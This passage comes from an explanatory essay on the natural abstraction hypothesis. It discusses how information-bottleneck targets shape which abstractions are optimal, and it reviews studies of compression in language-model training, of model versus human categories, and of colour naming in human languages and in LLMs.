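This is the best formal support for Wentworth's argument, because the target is just the rest of the system and the resulting abstraction is one physicists had already found useful. But someone still has to choose where the region ends and how wide the buffer is. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, point out that renormalization has no obvious counterpart to the target Y, since physicists normally discard detail below some length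 or energy scale. They show that, for Gaussian variables, the freedom to choose how that cutoff works corresponds to the freedom to choose Y. With a different Y, the procedure can rank features by something other than length, such as biological function.

### Another target, another abstraction

The main objection to basing the hypothesis on the bottleneck is that the principle selects an abstraction only after someone has chosen Y. The four-value example shows how much can depend on that choice. For the same four equally likely inputs, a second target could be 1 with probability 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. The best one-bit code for that target groups the first value with the third and the second with the fourth.

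| Code | Complexity (bits) | Information about the first target (bits) | Information about the second target (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First with second, third with fourth | 1 | 0.278 | 0 |
| First with third, second with fourth | 1 | 0.029 | 0.531 |
| All four values | 2 | 0.325 | 0.531 |

The code that suited the first target carries no information about the second, since the forecast for the second target is 0.5 in both of its groups. The two one-bit codes are also independent, so knowing an input's group under one doesn't help predict its group under the other. Two minds could therefore compress the same inputs perfectly for different targets and end up with abstractions that have nothing in common.

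In *Natural Abstraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, paulom (2023) reached similar conclusions for agents that want to act well. Such an agent observes the state of the world, reduces it to one of a limited number of signals, and chooses an action based only on the signal. The rule that turns states into signals is called an "information structure", and a utility function gives the payoff for each action in each state.

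Any way of dividing the states into groups is the best one for some utility function. One such function has an action for each group, with utility 1 in that group's states and 0 elsewhere. If we allow every utility function, all agents agree that one information structure is at least as good as another only when they could produce the second by blurring the first. They agree that extra detail never hurts, but not on which details to keep when they can't keep them all.

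The abstractions an agent learns can depend on its capacity as well as its goals. Suppose the world is a grid of 3 rows and 4 columns, and the agent earns either 4 points for correctly naming the row or 5 for correctly naming the column. With three signals, it should report the row and earn 4 points every time, because using three signals for four columns would earn only 3.75 on average. With four signals, it should report the column and earn 5. Rows and columns share no information, so an agent that gains a fourth signal should drop its old abstraction completely. These agents maximise points rather than I(T;Y), but the example suggests that two minds with the same goal might not share abstractions if their values of β differ slightly.

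The bottleneck doesn't behave like this, at least for jointly Gaussian variables and a fixed target. Kline and Palmer show that optimally compressing an optimal code gives another optimal code. Compressing at β₁ and then at β₂ is equivalent to compressing once at β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂ − 1), so two steps at 10 amount to one at about 5.3. In this case, a simpler mind's abstraction is always a coarser version of a more complex mind's.

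### How much agreement can be recovered

One reply is that most minds have similar prediction targets, because little about any system can affect them from a distance. If everything that several agents care about depends on X only through some summary S, none of them needs to know anything about X beyond S. In the four-value example, if the only thing detectable at a distance were whether X was in the first pair or the second, no distant target would resemble the example's second target.

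This reply narrows the choice of Y but doesn't remove it, because agents may still want different parts of S. The hypothesis is consistent with this, since in Chan and colleagues' breakdown different minds learn subsets of the same set of abstractions. One may track a gear's rotation speed and another its temperature. But under the hypothesis this set is also roughly discrete, so no mind tracks an arbitrary mixture of speed and temperature. No theorem supports this discreteness, and the bottleneck gives no reason to expect it. In the Gaussian case, if the target depends on a weighted sum of speed and temperature, that sum is the best one-dimensional summary, and its weights can vary smoothly.

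The set may also depend on how we describe the system. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the side may show up only in the centre of mass, so it is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob divide the observations in the same way.

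paulom gets more agreement by restricting what agents can care about. Suppose they care only about outcomes, and the same laws determine which outcome follows from each state and action. A single information structure can then be the best of its size for every agent, whatever outcome each one wants.

In one such world, the state has two features, one with four possible values and one with five. An action names a value of one feature and produces a chosen outcome if that value is right, except that actions based on the four-valued feature fail 1% of the time. With four signals, every agent should report the four-valued feature, which works 99% of the time, because reporting the five-valued feature would work only 80% of the time. With five signals, every agent should switch to the five-valued feature, which always works. Agents with the same number of signals therefore agree completely, but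 an agent with four signals shares no abstraction with an agent that has five.

In another of paulom's worlds, all agents agree on the best structure when they have 4 signals, disagree when they have 5 to 13, and agree again at 14. But the extra signals add little to anyone's payoff, and the best larger structures only subdivide the four original groups. If extra capacity carries a penalty, many agents would stop at 4. As paulom says, these worlds show only that an environment built to produce shared abstractions can produce them, and the open question is which realistic conditions would do the same.

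The flat returns in that last world suggest a reply to the worry about β. If the bottleneck bound rises steeply and then bends sharply, a wide range of β selects codes near the bend, so minds that value detail differently will still agree. An exact natural latent is the extreme case, where every β above 1 gives the same answer. The four-value example has a softer bend. Its two groups were the best hard code for the first target over a wide range of β, and the top of that range would rise without limit if the forecasts within each group moved closer together. How often real data have such bends is an empirical question, and even a perfect bend is specific to one choice of Y.

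*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), another LessWrong post, defends a weaker position that fits these results better. It compares abstractions to the body shape that sharks and dolphins evolved separately. Both animals needed to move fast through water, but both also had a backbone. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with a completely different body. Similarly, minds under similar pressures and in similar surroundings would form similar abstractions, but a change in architecture or training could make their abstractions differ. One commenter objected that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. That may be true, but the two minds in the four-value example still disagree even though both predict as well as one bit allows.

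### The same information in a different code

Two minds that keep exactly the same information may still not be able to understand each other, because mutual information doesn't depend on how a representation encodes that information. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute and reversible in principle, but infeasible to undo. The scrambled version of X has the maximum possible mutual information with X, but in practice is useless to anyone who needs to know X.

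The translation theorem has the same gap. It guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but that function might take too long to compute in practice. People who hope the hypothesis will make AI systems easier to understand need a stronger result, because they need the shared concepts to be recognisable.

Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, makes a related criticism after comparing what ten mathematical frameworks let one do with concepts. Information theory did well on abstraction and telling similar concepts apart. It offered no natural way to combine concepts, such as "horse" and "stripes" into "zebra", or to draw inferences from them, because it specifies what information a representation keeps but not how the representation is organised. Chan and colleagues mention a version of information theory that accounts for computational limits, which might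 fix part of the problem, but they expect that extending the results on natural abstractions to encodings could take significant further work.

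## What language models and human categories show

The four-value example proves only that two minds can compress the same inputs equally well while sharing no abstractions. Finding out whether real minds differ this much requires measurement. Researchers have measured how language models compress text and have compared the models' categories with people's.

### Compression in language-model training

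A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured complexity and relevant information in such models during training. They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints (copies saved during training). They used the versions with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

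Ideally, X would be all the text before a given point and Y all the text after it. But most long passages occur only once, so nobody can estimate their probabilities. Conklin and colleagues used contexts of one to four tokens instead. In the simplest version, X is the current token, Y is the next one, and T is the model's activations at the current token. Their "soft-entropy" estimator then works as follows:

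1. Scale each layer's vector of activations to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Pick 100 random directions and divide each vector among them, giving larger shares to the directions closest to its own.
3. Average the shares over all the text and compute the entropy of the result.
4. Do the same for each value of X separately, average those entropies by how often each value occurs, and subtract that average from the entropy in step 3.

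The difference, averaged over layers, is the complexity. Using Y instead of X in step 4 gives the relevant information. Conklin and colleagues ran this procedure on 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text.

In the 7B and 32B models, both quantities rose early in training. Complexity then fell slowly for most of the rest of training, and the models moved towards the bound. In the 7B model, complexity began to fall roughly when the prediction error levelled off, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account would predict. Both quantities also rose early in the 1B model, but it then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

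Conklin and colleagues conclude that small models have difficulty compressing, but in another family, Pythia, the 1.4B model compressed while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. The researchers think the 6.9B model was undertrained, since Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as the 1B OLMo2 model. The amount of text relative to a model's size may therefore matter more than size alone.

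The second phase also differs from the one reported in 2017. Complexity fell while relevant information held steady with one-token contexts, but both fell with contexts of three or four tokens. Conklin and colleagues suggest that both fell because any phrase in running text is an input at one point and a target at another, which makes it hard to compress inputs without also compressing targets. That explanation is plausible, but a stage that loses relevant information is not a compression phase in the original sense.

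### What the estimator measures

In small networks, the measured fall in complexity came from how researchers binned the activations, since the exact information could not fall. The new estimator avoids part of this problem. It uses only directions, so multiplying a layer's activations by ten does not change the estimate. X is also a short context, which no longer determines T because the same token produces different activations in different passages.

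However, the estimator still blurs the activations, while the model does not. The highest one-token complexity in any of the finished models was 0.15 of the maximum, which is about 1 bit, since the maximum with 100 directions is 6.6 bits. Identifying one token out of 50,000 can take up to 15.6 bits, and a model with only 1 bit of information about the current word could hardly write a sentence. The estimate therefore describes the coarse layout of the activations, not everything that later layers can use. The two phases also appeared with 50 directions and with two other text collections, so the layout probably does change in two phases.

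One-token complexity can also fall when a model gains information. Suppose "bank" first produces the same activations everywhere, then later produces different ones near "river" and near "loan". The activations for "bank" now vary more, so H(T|X) rises. Unless H(T) rises as much, I(X;T) falls, even though the model has only become better at using context. In the same study, the 1B model held more information about single tokens and less about context than the larger models did, which fits this explanation.

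### Closeness to the bound

Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true bottleneck bound because the algorithm began to fail for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens. They used the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y) instead and scored each model by the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which equals 1 on that line.

As they acknowledge, this line is generally looser than the true bound. In the four-value example, no code can score above 0.4. The optimal code at β = 3 scores 0.37, and keeping all four values, which is best when β is very large, scores only 0.16. Since the true bound starts at the origin and is concave, the ratio along it can only stay level or fall as complexity increases. Low-complexity codes therefore tend to score higher, even among optimal codes.

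If everything T carries about Y comes through X, a model close to the line should at least be close to the true bound, which lies on or below the line. This condition can fail when X is a single token, because the model also draws on earlier text, so T can contain information about the next token that the current token lacks. Relevant information could then exceed the measured complexity.

Scarce data are a further problem for the longer contexts, which appeared closer to the line. If every four-token context occurred only once in the sample, each X and each Y would identify a single position in the text. The two estimates would then be equal for any model, trained or not, and the ratio would be exactly 1. Conklin and colleagues warn that their four-token estimates are noisy, and some of those estimates crossed the line. Scarce data do not explain why a model moves during training when the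 context length stays the same.

Across 47 finished open-weight models, the score correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52), while relevant information alone did not (r = 0.08). Complexity alone had a correlation of −0.38, so the score may predict performance partly because it favors low complexity. The models come from only six families, whose members share designs and data, so they are not independent cases.

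Conklin and colleagues found that a better predictor of performance was how much information the activations contain about which of two answers people preferred, with a correlation of 0.76. Their preference data often favour the more correct answer, which probably strengthens the correlation. Still, the result suggests that performance depends on which information a model keeps, as well as how compactly it keeps it.

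### The same position with different concepts

Conklin and colleagues also report that models from different families approach "the same point on the bound", and suggest that they converge on a similar information structure. Approaching the same point doesn't imply a similar structure, though such convergence would be evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Suppose X is the result of two fair coin flips and Y is a copy of X. One code keeps the first flip and another keeps the second. Each has 1 bit of complexity and 1 bit of relevant information, so both lie at the same point on the bound, yet they share no information with each other. Similarly, in Kolchinsky and colleagues' experiments, networks with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

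Model families also split text into tokens differently, so even X and Y are not quite the same variables across families. Testing whether two systems share concepts requires comparing the concepts themselves.

### Everyday categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made such a comparison for over 40 models. They took their human data from three 1970s psychology studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They then sorted each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, an algorithm that tries to keep the vectors in each cluster close together.

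They scored the agreement by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The score was typically about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The paper's main text reports a mean of about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the first layer, but an appendix table lists no score above 0.29, so the exact level of agreement there is unclear.

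Models and people agreed much less on typicality, such as whether a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Shani and colleagues compared human ratings with the similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name. Most correlations were below 0.2, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method of representing words. Asking a model directly for typicality ratings might give higher correlations.

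Shani and colleagues then compared efficiency, using the score

I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster),

where C is the cluster and β = 1. Lower is better, and the models' clusters beat the human categories at every number of clusters tested. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that support flexible reasoning.

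Shani and colleagues say that they have no external target Y, so their study is not a direct test of the information bottleneck. They instead use distance between vectors, the kind of researcher-chosen distortion function that the bottleneck was meant to replace.

The comparison also favours the models. K-means searches for the clusters with the smallest squared distances in the model's own vector space, and the human categories were never optimised for that space. With the same number of groups, the human categories could normally get a better score only by having lower complexity, for example through more uneven sizes. The result shows that people don't group things by distance in a language model's vector space, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their categories waste information. The score also didn't predict how well 13 models performed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20,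 not significant).

### Colour names

Colour offers a more direct test because researchers can specify a target. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues analysed these data, along with data for American English, in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018).

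In Zaslavsky and colleagues' model, X is a speaker's slightly blurred mental impression of a chip, Y is the colour the speaker is thinking of, and T is the word. Complexity is how much information the word carries about the impression, and relevant information is how much it gives a listener about the colour. The blur is a bell curve in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. The calculation also depends on how often speakers want to talk about each colour, which they estimated from the naming data. They tested the model on languages left out of that estimate.

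For each language, they found the β at which its naming system came closest to optimal. The average shortfall was 0.18 bits. The average distance between each language's categories and those of the optimal system at that β was also 0.18, on a scale where 0 means identical. Under a rival principle, which measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, the average shortfall was 0.70 bits and the average distance was 0.47.

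In this model, only β varied between languages. As β rises, the optimal system splits its colour categories one after another, much like the four-value code. Much of the variation between languages therefore looks like different amounts of detail in the same sequence of abstractions. This is good evidence that minds with the same target can arrive at related categories, although the similarity of human eyes may also contribute.

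Closeness to the bound alone would not have shown this. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated random naming systems with bell-curve categories. These were often closer to the bound than real languages, and some did not resemble human systems.

### Why people look efficient in one study and not the other

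The two studies used very different standards of efficiency:

| | Colour names | Everyday categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The colour the speaker has in mind | None |
| Basis for similarity | Human colour perception | Distance in a model's vector space |
| Trade-off | β fitted to each language | β = 1 throughout |
| Human categories compared with | The best possible codes | Clusters chosen to keep distances small |

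People look efficient when the standard is built from human perception, but not when it is built from a model's vectors. The choice of β also matters, because in the second study it sets the exchange rate between bits and squared distance, which has no natural value.

The difference between colours and objects is probably not the main reason. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, applied the colour model to names for household containers and found that these were also near the bound. Categories such as birds and furniture might look efficient too, given a suitable target.

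### Colour names in language models

Language models can reproduce some human colour distinctions. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, when prompted in Russian, split blue into lighter and darker categories, as Russian speakers do.

In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) showed 39 models the 330 colour chips, as numbers or images, and had them name each chip with one of 14 English colour terms. Many models had simpler naming systems than English speakers do. Gemini 2.0 and the 27B version of Gemma 3 came close to English, but the 70B version of Llama 3.3 did not, so larger models were not always closer to English. The 32B OLMo2 model's categories resembled those of other languages in the World Color Survey more than those of English.

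In Conklin and colleagues' study, the same model compressed during pretraining, the main stage of training on text, and moved towards the bound for text. Imel and Zaslavsky found that its agreement with English colour categories increased only slightly during that stage. Most of the increase came later, when its developers trained it to follow instructions.

A model that names colours well could be repeating patterns in its training text. To test this, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted an experiment that others had run with people. They began with random groupings of the chips under made-up labels. They showed a model a sample of the labelled chips, described only as "features", and the model then labelled all 330. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round.

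In all four models tested, the systems approached the bound after about four rounds and became more like human ones. Only Gemini covered the full range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three ended with simpler systems. When Imel and Zaslavsky shifted Gemini's final categories around the colour wheel, their efficiency and similarity to human languages dropped significantly. The results for the other models were less clear.

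The labels were new to the models, but the colours were given as standard red, green and blue values, which are common in online text. When Imel and Zaslavsky used CIELAB coordinates in the English naming task, even the best models did poorly. Part of the result may therefore come from what the models learned from human writing about colour, and Imel and Zaslavsky say the source of the bias is unclear.

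Networks that learn colour names from scratch are better evidence on this point. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a game that required communicating about colours. The resulting naming systems fell in much the same region of the information plane as human languages, and this depended on the networks using discrete signals, like words. So neither human biology nor human text seems necessary for this kind of efficiency. But the game rewarded the networks for telling colours apart, so their target was much like the human one.
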